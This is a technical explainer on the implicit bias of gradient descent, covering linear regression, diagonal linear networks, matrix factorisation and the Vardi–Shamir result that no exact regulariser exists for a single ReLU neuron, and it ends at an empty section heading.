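# Implicit bias in nonlinear neural networks: what infinite-width limits and local analysis establish, and why global analysis is hard

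## What is implicit bias, and what would it mean to characterise it?

Implicit bias, also called implicit regularisation, is a training algorithm's preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, even though no term in the loss favours them. Researchers began studying it because neural networks usually have far more parameters than training examples, so many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly. In the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, Vardi (2022) notes that most of these settings predict poorly on new data, but gradient-based training tends to find ones that predict well.

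Networks with the same training loss can behave differently on new inputs. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used different optimisers to train two language models of three billion parameters to nearly the same loss (1.606 and 1.602). One model solved 44% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and the other solved 59%. Averaged over all eight benchmarks, the gap was smaller, at 37.1% against 40.3%.

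### Networks, losses and gradient descent

A neural network computes an output f(x; θ) by passing an input x through layers of simple units called neurons. Here θ is the list of all the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed function, the activation, to that sum. Much of the theory concerns the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). The width of a network is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth is the number of layers.

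The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network fits its training examples. For regression, where the labels are real numbers, the usual choice is the squared loss, L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)², where xᵢ is the i-th training input and yᵢ its label. An overparameterised network has more weights than training examples. Many different weight settings can usually fit all the examples exactly, and together these settings form the zero-loss set. Adding a term to L that grows with the size of the weights is explicit regularisation, which favours small weights by design. Implicit bias is any preference for some zero-loss settings over others that remains when L contains no such term.

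Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves them a short distance in the direction that reduces the loss fastest: θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η∇L(θ(k)), where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient ∇L from a random subset of the examples at each step. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so the weights follow the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Theorists often prefer gradient flow because it is often easier to analyse, though a computer can run only the version with finite steps (*Compressive Sensing*, 2026).

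### An exact characterisation

In its strongest form, a characterisation of implicit bias is a formula for the solution that training selects. It consists of a regulariser R, a function that assigns a number to each weight setting, with the following property. Whenever training converges to a point θ(∞) of zero loss, that point minimises R over the zero-loss set:

θ(∞) ∈ argmin R(θ) subject to L(θ) = 0.

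Such a function lets us identify the end of this path by finding the point of this set with the smallest R, without following the motion itself. The function can also help explain generalisation, since learning theory has bounds on the error of predictors with small norm.

The definition applies only when training converges to a point of zero loss. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, point out that gradient flow on a nonlinear network need not reach a global minimum. A theorem about R therefore assumes convergence, which has to be proved separately. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) describes reliance on this assumption as a common limitation of the literature.

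R must also be the same function for every training set, although it may depend on the starting point. Otherwise the task is trivial, because, as Vardi and Shamir observe, anyone could run the training and set R to 0 at the weights it returned and to 1 everywhere else, and learn nothing. A constant R is equally useless, because every zero-loss point minimises it. Researchers therefore look for a non-constant function that they can write down before seeing the data.

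### Linear regression

Linear regression has such a function, and the proof takes a few lines. The model is f(x; w) = w·x, with one weight per input coordinate and more coordinates than examples. The gradient of the squared loss is

∇L(w) = Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

The gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs whatever the current weights, so the total displacement w(t) − w(0) lies in the span of the inputs at every time t.

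Suppose now that training ends at a zero-loss point w*, and let v be any other zero-loss point. Both fit the data, so v·xᵢ = yᵢ = w*·xᵢ for each i, which makes v − w* perpendicular to every training input. The displacement w* − w(0) is a combination of those inputs, so v − w* is perpendicular to it as well. By Pythagoras,

‖v − w(0)‖² = ‖v − w*‖² + ‖w* − w(0)‖²,

and v lies strictly farther from the start than w* does. Training ends at the zero-loss point closest to where it began. The regulariser is R(w) = ‖w − w(0)‖, which for a start at zero is just the Euclidean norm of the weights.

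Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) give a more general form of this argument in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. It holds for any loss with a unique finite minimum at the correct prediction, and for stochastic gradients, since a gradient from a subset of examples still lies in the span. It also holds for the usual forms of momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one, if training starts from zero.

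A single training example illustrates the result. Suppose the input is (2, 1) and the label is 5. Weights (a, b) fit the data when 2a + b = 5, so the zero-loss set is a line in the plane. The gradient is (2a + b − 5)·(2, 1), so the weights can move only along the direction (2, 1). Starting from (0, 0), they move through the points (2s, s) and reach the line at (2, 1), where s = 1. Starting from (1, −2), they move through (1 + 2s, −2 + s) and reach the line at (3, −1), also where s = 1.

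Both solutions have zero loss. On the new input (1, 0), the first predicts 2 and the second predicts 3; on (0, 1), they predict 1 and −1. They agree only on multiples of the training input. Each step multiplies the error 2a + b − 5 by 1 − 5η, so the step size η changes how fast the weights approach the line, but not where they end up. With η = 1/5, they reach the line in one step. With η above 2/5, the error grows, so training never reaches zero loss and the characterisation does not apply.

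This characterisation depends on the algorithm as well as the model. Natural gradient descent multiplies each gradient by a matrix that may depend on the current weights, so the steps can leave the span. Gunasekar and colleagues ran one version of it on a linear model with the single input (1, 2) and label 1, and found that from the same start, different step sizes led to different zero-loss points. In the limit of infinitely small steps, an exact formula holds again, but with a non-Euclidean measure of distance from the start. For steepest descent with respect to a general norm, they found that even infinitely small steps do not always lead to the nearest solution in that norm. So for some algorithms, an exact R may not exist even for a linear model.

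### Linear classification

In classification with labels +1 and −1, a linear model predicts the sign of w·x. The usual losses, such as the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), keep falling as a correct prediction becomes more confident, but never reach zero. If some w classifies every example correctly (the data are linearly separable), doubling w lowers the loss further. No finite w minimises the loss and the zero-loss set is empty, so the definition of R has to be adjusted. Researchers instead study the direction w/‖w‖, which alone determines the predicted labels.

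Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, determined that direction. On separable data, with a sufficiently small fixed step size and from any starting point, the loss tends to zero and the norm of w grows without bound, while w/‖w‖ converges to the maximum-margin separator. This is the direction of the vector that solves

minimise ‖w‖ subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i,

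and geometrically it is the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The Euclidean norm is again the quantity that training minimises, now under margin constraints. The start drops out of the answer, because any initial weights become negligible beside weights that grow for ever.

This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ), so once the weights are large, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient. The weights then grow along a combination of those examples with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin solution.

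A two-example problem can be solved by hand and shows gradient flow converging slowly to the maximum-margin direction. The examples are (1, 0) with label +1 and (0, −2) with label −1, and the logistic loss is replaced by its exponential approximation. For weights (a, b), the loss is then exp(−a) + exp(−2b). Any positive a and b classify both examples correctly, but the maximum-margin direction is (1, ½), where b/a = 0.5. Gradient flow from (0, 0) has the exact solution a = log(1 + t), b = ½ log(1 + 4t). At t = 100, the loss is about 0.012 and b/a is about 0.65. At t = 1,000,000, the loss is about 0.00000125, but b/a is still about 0.55.

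Soudry and colleagues proved that this gap is typical. The loss falls like 1/t, but for almost all datasets the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t, so halving that error requires squaring the training time. They suggest that this is one reason further training can improve a classifier that already makes no training errors. They also stress that the result is specific to gradient descent, and that an adaptive method such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, has a different bias.

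### Weaker targets

Few nonlinear networks allow an exact formula. *Compressive Sensing* states that implicit regularisation is not expected to always take the form of a simple minimisation problem. For a single ReLU neuron with the squared loss, Vardi and Shamir proved that no non-trivial R exists. Most results on nonlinear networks therefore aim for less than the definition above requires.

One option is a formula that holds up to a constant factor. Vardi and Shamir showed that if gradient flow on a single ReLU neuron starts at zero and converges to a zero-loss point, the norm of that point is at most twice the smallest norm in the zero-loss set. When the smallest norm is modest, this bound is enough for standard guarantees about new data, but it describes the solution itself only loosely. In the regression example, a factor of 2 allows every point on the line 2a + b = 5 from about (0.27,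 4.46) to (3.73, −2.46), and those weights make very different predictions.

Another is to let the description depend on the data in some restricted way, or to prove it only for certain kinds of data. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, studied models with one or two ReLU neurons on random inputs of very high dimension. With high probability, gradient descent ends close to, but not exactly at, the minimum-norm solution. For n examples whose d coordinates are independent with unit variance, the distance between the two is of order √(n/d). In their proofs, the minimum-norm solution is a linear fit to a subset of the training examples, and that subset can depend on the data, whereas linear regression always uses every example.

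A theorem may also give conditions that the limit must satisfy without identifying the limit. The main result for deep classifiers is of this kind, and it concerns homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. According to Vardi's survey, Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, showed that the weights of such a network converge in direction to a KKT point of a maximum-margin problem, provided that training first reaches a small enough loss. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, but in these networks it need not be even a local optimum. Vardi compares this to proving that a minimisation ends where the gradient is zero, without proving that the end point is a minimum.

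Finally, a result may describe a single phase of training. The theorem on homogeneous networks is also an example, since it applies only once the loss is small and does not cover how training got there.

### Local and global analysis

Local analysis is valid near one point or in one phase of training, for example close to the initial weights or after the loss has become small. Global analysis follows the whole path from start to limit. The difference is easy to miss in linear regression, where the gradient always lies in the span of the inputs. That span is fixed, so this fact holds along the whole path. In a ReLU network, the gradient depends on which neurons are active for which examples. That pattern can change as the weights move, so a fact about the gradient at the start may no longer hold halfway through.

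A correct statement about the limit of training may not hold when training stops at a finite time. Vardi cites an analysis of certain linear networks in which training stops at a small fixed loss, such as 10⁻¹⁰. If the initialisation scale (the overall size of the starting weights) is large relative to that loss, the solution at the stopping time minimises a different norm from the one minimised in the limit.

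Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, summarise evidence that training has two stages. In a short initial stage, training jumps between basins of attraction (regions of weight space that lead to different minima). In a much longer second stage, it stays inside one region where the loss is locally convex, which makes this stage easier to analyse because the tools of convex optimisation apply. Pascanu and colleagues argue that the choice of optimiser can steer the early jumps and so lead training to a qualitatively different minimum. A local analysis that begins after those jumps cannot explain why training entered one region rather than another.

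## In which models can the bias be written as an exact formula?

Exact formulas exist for some models that are linear in the input but nonlinear in their weights. Like linear regression, such a model predicts w·x, but it calculates w from the weights that training adjusts. It can still represent every linear function, so its zero-loss predictors are the same as those of linear regression. But training follows a different path, which is enough to change the predictor it selects.

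### The diagonal linear network

In a diagonal linear network, each input coordinate passes through its own hidden units, separately from the others. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analyses a version with two weights per coordinate, uⱼ and vⱼ, and effective weight wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ². The subtraction allows wⱼ to take either sign. All the uⱼ and vⱼ start at the same value α > 0, so every effective weight starts at zero.

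Let rᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ be the part of label i that the model has not yet fitted. For the squared loss, the chain rule gives the gradient flow

duⱼ/dt = 2uⱼ Σᵢ rᵢxᵢⱼ and dvⱼ/dt = −2vⱼ Σᵢ rᵢxᵢⱼ.

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so the solutions are exponentials. Let sᵢ(t) be the integral of rᵢ from time 0 to t, and let zⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢxᵢⱼ. Then uⱼ = α exp(2zⱼ) and vⱼ = α exp(−2zⱼ), so

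wⱼ = α² (exp(4zⱼ) − exp(−4zⱼ)) = 2α² sinh(4zⱼ).

Inverting the hyperbolic sine gives

arcsinh(wⱼ/2α²) = 4 Σᵢ sᵢxᵢⱼ.

The right-hand side is the j-th coordinate of a linear combination of the training inputs. The vector with entries arcsinh(wⱼ/2α²) therefore stays in the span of the inputs throughout training, as w itself does in linear regression from a zero start.

The regulariser is the function whose gradient is this vector. Integrating each coordinate gives

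R(w) = Σⱼ [ wⱼ arcsinh(wⱼ/2α²) − √(wⱼ² + 4α⁴) + 2α² ],

which is strictly convex because arcsinh is an increasing function. Suppose training converges to a zero-loss point w*, and let w′ be another one. As in linear regression, w′ − w* is perpendicular to every training input, and so to ∇R(w*). A strictly convex function lies above its tangent planes, so

R(w′) > R(w*) + ∇R(w*)·(w′ − w*) = R(w*).

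Training therefore ends at the unique minimiser of R over the zero-loss set. The proof does not use the values of sᵢ, which depend on the residuals throughout training and would be very hard to calculate.

### The effect of initialisation scale

The formula contains α, so the starting scale affects the solution even though the network starts as the zero function for every α. When α is large, wⱼ/2α² is small, arcsinh(z) is close to z, and R(w) is close to Σⱼ wⱼ²/4α². Training then approximately minimises the squared Euclidean (ℓ2) norm, as linear regression does when trained from zero. This is the linearised regime, in which the tangent kernel (the inner product of the weight-gradients at two inputs) hardly changes.

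When α is small, R(w) is close to Σⱼ |wⱼ| (log(|wⱼ|/α²) − 1). Dividing by log(1/α²), which does not change which w minimises R, leaves Σⱼ |wⱼ| plus a correction that vanishes as α goes to zero. Training then approximately minimises the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, which favours solutions with many weights equal to zero.

Both limits appear in the regression example from the previous section, which has input (2, 1) and zero-loss condition 2a + b = 5. The derivation above requires arcsinh(a/2α²) = 2c and arcsinh(b/2α²) = c for some number c, so a = 2α² sinh(2c) and b = 2α² sinh(c). Substituting these into the zero-loss condition leaves one equation for c.

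| α | c | a = 2α² sinh(2c) | b = 2α² sinh(c) | 2a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.062 | 2.49 | 0.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 2.04 | 0.92 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The point (2, 1) has the smallest Euclidean norm on the line, and (2.5, 0) has the smallest ℓ1 norm. On the new input (0, 1), the three trained networks predict 0.02, 0.92 and 1.00.

As α shrinks, the trained weights can approach the ℓ1 solution much more slowly than this example suggests. If the input is (1.1, 1) instead, the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm is about (4.55, 0), but training from α = 0.01 ends at about (3.36, 1.30). Reducing the second weight to 0.02 would require an α of about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Woodworth and colleagues proved that a polynomially large α is enough to come close to the ℓ2 solution, whereas their guarantee for the ℓ1 solution requires an exponentially small α. They also showed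 that some problems require such a small α, and suggest that this is one reason the small-initialisation limit has been difficult to reach in experiments.

The difference matters for prediction when the true weight vector is sparse. If only r of the d true weights are non-zero and the inputs are Gaussian, the ℓ1 solution predicts well from on the order of r log d examples, while the ℓ2 solution needs on the order of d. However, training from a smaller initialization takes longer to leave the neighbourhood of u = v = 0, a saddle point of the loss where the gradient vanishes.

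The relative sizes of the starting weights also affect the bias, except in the small-α limit. If coordinate j starts at αkⱼ instead of α, the large-α regulariser becomes the weighted sum Σⱼ wⱼ²/kⱼ², while the small-α limit is still the ℓ1 norm.

R differs from the regulariser that would apply if training found the zero-loss weights (u, v) nearest to their starting values, as it does in linear regression. Woodworth and colleagues computed this nearest-point regulariser and found that it has the same limits as R for large and small α, but approaches the ℓ1 norm at a polynomial rate in α, much faster than R does.

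For wⱼ = uⱼᴰ − vⱼᴰ with D of 3 or more, Woodworth and colleagues again found an exact regulariser, with the same ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits but different behaviour between them. A polynomially small α is now enough for the ℓ1 limit, so deeper networks reach it from more practical starting scales. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) studies deep networks and a more general two-layer family as the starting scale goes to zero. For finite steps and stochastic gradients, *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) proves convergence under a bound on the step size and relates the solution reached to a weighted ℓ1 problem.

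### Mirror flow and the commuting condition

The derivation works because the motion of w depends only on w and the loss. From wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ² and the conserved product uⱼvⱼ = α², it follows that uⱼ² + vⱼ² = √(wⱼ² + 4α⁴), and the chain rule gives

dwⱼ/dt = −4 √(wⱼ² + 4α⁴) · ∂L/∂wⱼ.

A weight near zero moves slowly when α is small, and a large weight moves at a speed proportional to its size. The weights that grow first therefore speed up as they grow and can fit the data before the others have moved far, which explains the preference for sparse solutions.

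The equation is an example of a mirror flow, which has the general form

d∇R(w)/dt = −∇L(w), or equivalently dw/dt = −(∇²R(w))⁻¹ ∇L(w),

for a fixed strictly convex function R. (The factor 4 above only changes the unit of time.) The Hessian ∇²R(w), the matrix of second derivatives, defines a way of measuring lengths near each point w. Mirror flow is gradient flow with respect to these lengths, so its geometry varies from place to place but does not depend on the data or on how training reached w. The proof for the diagonal network then applies to any mirror flow on a linear model: if ∇R is zero at the start, any zero-loss limit minimises R over the zero-loss set.

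A general reparameterised model has weights θ and effective weights w = G(θ). Gradient flow on θ gives dw/dt = −J Jᵀ ∇L(w), where J is the matrix of derivatives of G. The matrix J Jᵀ depends on θ, and different θ can produce the same w, so in general the motion of w is not a mirror flow. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, gave a condition under which it is. For every pair of effective weights Gᵢ and Gⱼ,

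∇²Gⱼ ∇Gᵢ − ∇²Gᵢ ∇Gⱼ = 0 at every θ.

This condition means that the gradient flows of the separate effective weights commute. Moving θ along −∇Gᵢ for time s and along −∇Gⱼ for time t leads to the same point in either order. The position of θ then depends only on how far training has pushed each effective weight in total, not on the order of the pushes. Li and colleagues proved that if J also has full rank and the flows satisfy a technical condition on where they exist, gradient flow on θ produces a mirror flow in w. The function R depends on G and the starting point, but not on the loss.

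The diagonal network meets the commuting condition because each wⱼ has its own weights uⱼ and vⱼ. Woodworth and colleagues had assumed that training this network converges to zero loss, and Li and colleagues proved that it does from any positive starting weights. They also proved a converse, that every mirror flow with a smooth R arises from gradient flow under some reparameterisation. The commuting condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Li and colleagues derived a slightly weaker necessary condition and conjectured that it is also sufficient.

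### Balancedness

The conserved product uⱼvⱼ is a special case of a law that holds for layered networks generally. Take a linear network with two layers, W₁ and W₂, which computes Mx with M = W₂W₁. Let Γ be the gradient of the loss with respect to M. Gradient flow gives

dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀΓ and dW₂/dt = −ΓW₁ᵀ.

By the product rule, W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ have the same derivative, −W₂ᵀΓW₁ᵀ − W₁ΓᵀW₂. The matrix W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ therefore stays constant throughout training, whatever the data. Its trace, the difference between the squared norms of the two layers, is also constant. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) studies this property, called balancedness.

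The conservation law for norms also holds for ReLU networks. If a neuron contributes c·σ(a·x) to the output, multiplying its incoming weights a by a positive factor has the same effect on the output as multiplying its outgoing weight c by that factor. The derivatives of ‖a‖² and c² along gradient flow are therefore equal, so ‖a‖² − c² is constant. With a finite step size η, this difference can change by an amount of order η² at each step.

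In the diagonal network, setting p = u + v and q = u − v writes the effective weight u² − v² as the product pq of two scalar layers. The difference p² − q² equals 4uv, which stays at its initial value of 4α². The scale α in the formula for R therefore measures the imbalance between the two layers.

An initialization is balanced if W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, which is approximately true when all the weights start close to zero. The velocity of the product M then depends only on M and Γ, so M follows its own equation, as w does in the diagonal network. For full matrices, however, this does not guarantee a mirror flow.

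### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation trains M = W₂W₁, or M = UUᵀ in the symmetric case, to fit a set of measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries of M. In matrix completion, each measurement is a single observed entry, and the aim is to predict the missing ones. The model has no activation function. If the inner dimension is large enough, M can be any matrix when M = W₂W₁, and any symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues when M = UUᵀ.

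Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, tested this model on 50 × 50 matrices of rank 2, using 300 random measurements. Many matrices fit these measurements exactly, but gradient descent with small steps, started near zero, came close to the true one. Its solutions had nearly the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of all matrices that fit the measurements, even when there were only 25 measurements, too few to recover the true matrix. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that as the starting point shrinks to zero, gradient flow on a full-size factorisation converges to the zero-loss matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, provided that the limit exists and has zero loss.

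They proved the conjecture for starts proportional to the identity when the matrices of measurement coefficients Aᵢ commute (AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ). The Aᵢ then share the same eigenvectors, so the problem reduces to a diagonal network acting on the eigenvalues of M, whose ℓ1 norm is the nuclear norm of M. For very wide factorisations W₂W₁ with commuting measurements, Woodworth and colleagues also found the intermediate formula, which applies the diagonal-network regulariser to the spectrum of M. It changes from the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) as the effective starting scale grows.

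Measurements of single entries of M = UUᵀ usually do not commute, meaning that the result of following their gradients depends on the order. For example, let U be a column of two numbers (p, q), so that M₁₁ = p² and M₁₂ = pq, and start at (1, 0). Following the gradient of M₁₁ downhill until p has halved, and then that of M₁₂ for a time t, leads to (½ cosh t, −½ sinh t). The opposite order leads to (½ cosh t, −sinh t). The argument for the diagonal network therefore fails here. Li and colleagues used this to prove that gradient flow on UUᵀ cannot in general be a mirror flow for any R. Their result rules out a general formula based on mirror flow, but does not by itself exclude a regulariser of some other kind.

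*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) reported experiments in which factorisations recovered low-rank matrices better than nuclear-norm minimisation did, and suggested that perhaps no simple norm describes the bias. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020), Razin and Cohen proved this with a 2 × 2 completion problem. The observed entries are M₁₂ = M₂₁ = 1 and M₂₂ = 0, and M₁₁ is free. The nuclear norm of a zero-loss matrix is √(M₁₁² + 4), which is smallest at M₁₁ = 0.

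Every zero-loss matrix has determinant −1. Razin and Cohen showed that, from a balanced start, gradient flow never changes the sign of the determinant. If the determinant is positive at the start, then M₁₁M₂₂ > M₁₂M₂₁ throughout training. As the loss falls to zero, the right-hand side tends to 1 and M₂₂ tends to 0, so M₁₁ must grow without bound. Every norm of M goes to infinity, while M comes closer to a matrix of rank 1. For example, the zero-loss matrix with M₁₁ = 10 has singular values of about 10.1 and 0.1.

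Under common random initializations, the determinant starts positive with probability one half, however small the weights are. The argument relies on the loss reaching zero in the limit, which Razin and Cohen proved for two layers starting from a small multiple of the identity and observed more widely in experiments. The conclusion does not depend on divergence to infinity. If the observed M₂₂ is 0.01 instead of 0, then by the same sign argument M₁₁ must be at least 100 in any zero-loss limit, although M₁₁ = 0.01 would give a nuclear norm of only 2.

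The version with M₂₂ = 0 does not formally contradict the nuclear-norm conjecture, because the conjecture assumes that a limit exists. In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) gave a direct counterexample, a symmetric 4 × 4 completion problem with six observed entries, each equal to 1 or 100. A rank-2 matrix fits these entries with nuclear norm 400, but gradient flow with initialization tending to zero converges to a rank-1 matrix with nuclear norm 20,002.

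In their explanation, training raises the rank one step at a time. Near zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to M is almost constant, so U approximately follows the linear equation dU/dt = QU, where Q is minus that gradient at M = 0. U grows fastest along the eigenvector of Q with the largest eigenvalue, and if U starts small enough, M is almost exactly rank 1 by the time it reaches a noticeable size. M then approaches a point where the loss has no downhill direction among rank-1 matrices. If that point does not fit the data, M eventually leaves it along the top eigenvector of the new negative gradient, and the process repeats with rank 2.

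The steps are easiest to see when the whole matrix is observed and training starts from M = αI. Each eigenvalue μ of the target then appears in M at about time log(1/α)/(2μ). With α = 10⁻⁶, an eigenvalue of 4 appears at about time 1.7 and an eigenvalue of 1 at about time 6.9. A smaller α lengthens the interval between these times.

Li and colleagues call the corresponding procedure greedy low-rank learning. They proved that if the largest eigenvalue of Q is positive and unique, gradient flow matches the procedure's first phase in the limit as the starting weights shrink to zero. If that phase ends at a global minimum of the loss, gradient flow ends there too. Their analysis of the later phases makes further technical assumptions, including that the flow approaches each intermediate point from a suitable direction. In experiments on 20 × 20 matrices of rank 3 with 30% of the entries observed,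 the paths of gradient flow and greedy low-rank learning got closer as the starting weights shrank. With three or more layers, the agreement depends much less on tiny starting weights, but the theorem for that case covers only the early part of training.

The nuclear norm remains useful in some problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that low-rank recovery results hold under restricted isometry, which requires the measurements to approximately preserve the size of low-rank matrices. Without such conditions, greedy low-rank learning describes the solution by the steps that lead to it, and there is no known function R that would identify the solution without following those steps.

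## Why does no such formula exist for a single ReLU neuron?

A single ReLU neuron, f(x; w) = σ(w·x), differs from linear regression only in the activation σ. Vardi and Shamir proved that when it is trained with the squared loss, the only candidates for a regulariser R are functions that are constant everywhere except possibly at w = 0. Matrix factorisation, by contrast, may still have a regulariser that nobody has found.

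### Strictly monotonic activations

If σ is strictly monotonic (always increasing or always decreasing), the result for linear regression still holds. Each label yᵢ then corresponds to exactly one value of w·xᵢ, so the zero-loss conditions are the linear equations w·xᵢ = σ⁻¹(yᵢ). The gradient is

∇L(w) = Σᵢ (σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ) σ′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ,

which is still a linear combination of the training inputs, so the proof for linear regression applies again. If gradient flow converges to zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss point nearest its start. Vardi and Shamir assume convergence, but cite earlier work by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi that guarantees it when σ is continuously differentiable and its slope stays between two positive constants.

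For a ReLU neuron, the gradient is still a combination of the inputs, but an example with label 0 only requires w·x ≤ 0, since σ(z) = 0 for every z ≤ 0. Two zero-loss points can therefore differ in a direction that is not perpendicular to x, and the proof fails. This cannot happen if every label is positive, so the proof still holds in that case, and any counterexample needs at least one example with label 0.

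### The counterexample

Vardi and Shamir use the three inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, g, g), with labels 16, 18 and 0, where g ≥ 0 can vary. The first two labels are positive, so a zero-loss point must satisfy 3w₁ − w₂ = 16 and 4w₁ + 2w₂ = 18, which gives w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. For every g > 0, the third example adds the condition w₂ + w₃ ≤ 0, or w₃ ≤ 1, so the zero-loss set is the same half-line of points (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 1. If g = 0, the third input is the zero vector and s can be any number.

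Training starts from w = 0. The slope of the ReLU at zero is a convention, and Vardi and Shamir set it to 1 because the weights would never move if it were 0. The zero-loss point nearest the start is (5, −1, 0) for every g, but gradient flow reaches it only when g = 0.

| g | Time at which the third example switches off | Final value of w₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no effect on training) | 0 |
| 1 | between 0.169 and 0.170 | between −0.045 and −0.035 |
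| 2 | between 0.138 and 0.139 | between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| 5 | between 0.086 and 0.087 | between −0.22 and −0.20 |

These solutions make different predictions. On the new input (0, 0, −1), the trained neuron outputs 0 for g = 0, about 0.04 for g = 1 and about 0.21 for g = 5.

The difference arises early in training. At the start, the weights move with velocity 16·(3, −1, 0) + 18·(4, 2, 0) = (120, 20, 0), so w₂ rises at first even though it must eventually fall to −1. While w₂ + w₃ is positive, the neuron is active on the third example and its output exceeds the label 0. Training on that example then lowers both w₂ and w₃ at the rate g²(w₂ + w₃), which makes w₃ negative.

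The first two examples soon start to pull w₂ down as well. When w₂ + w₃ reaches zero, the third example switches off and stops contributing to the gradient. The other two inputs have 0 as their third coordinate, so w₃ stays fixed from then on. The other weights converge to 5 and −1, as in linear regression on the first two examples. Vardi and Shamir proved that the third example never switches on again.

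Linear regression on the same three examples would follow the same path until the switch. After that, the error on the third example would change sign and push w₃ up, and training would end at (5, −1, 1). The ReLU removes this correction, so the final value of w₃ depends on how strongly the third example pushed it while active. A larger g pushes w₃ further, even though the example switches off sooner. The zero-loss set is the same for every positive g, so the set alone cannot determine which of its points training reaches.

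### Why R must be constant

Suppose some function R describes the bias exactly. Let p = (5, −1, 0) be the limit for g = 0, and q = (5, −1, −c) the limit for g = 5, where c is about 0.21. Both points have zero loss on both datasets. Training with g = 0 ends at p, so R(p) ≤ R(q). Training with g = 5 ends at q, so R(q) ≤ R(p). Therefore R(p) = R(q), and this value is the minimum of R over all points (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0.

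The next step extends this equality to other points. Rotating all the inputs rotates the whole training path, and multiplying all the labels by a positive number multiplies the path by the same number. The step from p to q is perpendicular to p, and its length is k = c/√26, or about 0.04, times the length of p. By rotating and rescaling the data, we can turn p into any non-zero vector w, and the step into any perpendicular vector v of length k‖w‖. Hence, for all such w and v,

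R(w) = R(w + v), and R(w) ≤ R(w + βv) for every β ≥ 0.

R therefore depends only on the length of w. If w and w′ are close together and have the same length, some point u is one such perpendicular step away from both, so R(w) = R(u) = R(w′). Any two vectors of the same length are connected by a chain of vectors of that length, each close to the next, so R is equal at both.

R cannot depend on the length either. Each perpendicular step multiplies the length by √(1 + k²), so R has the same value at lengths r, r√(1 + k²), r(1 + k²) and so on without limit. By the inequality above, R never decreases as the length grows, so it must also be constant between these lengths.

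The proof makes no assumptions about R, not even continuity. Since training always starts from zero, letting R depend on the starting point would not avoid the result. R can take a different value at w = 0, because no rotation or rescaling turns p into zero. Padding the inputs with zeros extends the theorem from three dimensions to any higher dimension.

The theorem goes further than the matrix-completion result of Razin and Cohen, which ruled out only norms. But it applies only if R must be exactly minimal. With g = 5, each perpendicular step increases the length by less than 0.1%, so the proof needs roughly 800 steps to double it. If R only had to be approximately minimal, small errors could add up over these steps, and the argument would fail.

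### The factor-of-two bound

An approximate description does exist. Let w* be any zero-loss point, so that yᵢ = σ(w*·xᵢ). Along gradient flow,

d/dt ½‖w − w*‖² = −Σᵢ (σ(w·xᵢ) − σ(w*·xᵢ)) σ′(w·xᵢ) (w·xᵢ − w*·xᵢ).

The ReLU never decreases, so the first and last factors in each term cannot have opposite signs, and the slope σ′ is never negative. The right-hand side is therefore at most zero, which means that the weights never move further away from w*. If training converges to a zero-loss point w(∞), the triangle inequality gives

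‖w(∞) − w(0)‖ ≤ ‖w(∞) − w*‖ + ‖w* − w(0)‖ ≤ 2‖w* − w(0)‖.

Choosing w* as the zero-loss point nearest the start shows that training ends at most twice as far from the start as w* is. Vardi and Shamir proved this for every starting point and every non-decreasing activation.

In the counterexample, the bound allows any final w₃ from about −8.8 to 1, but the largest deviation in the table is about −0.2, and the norm of that solution is less than 0.1% above the minimum. The example therefore rules out an exact formula, although the minimum-norm solution is a very good approximation in this case.

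### One hidden neuron

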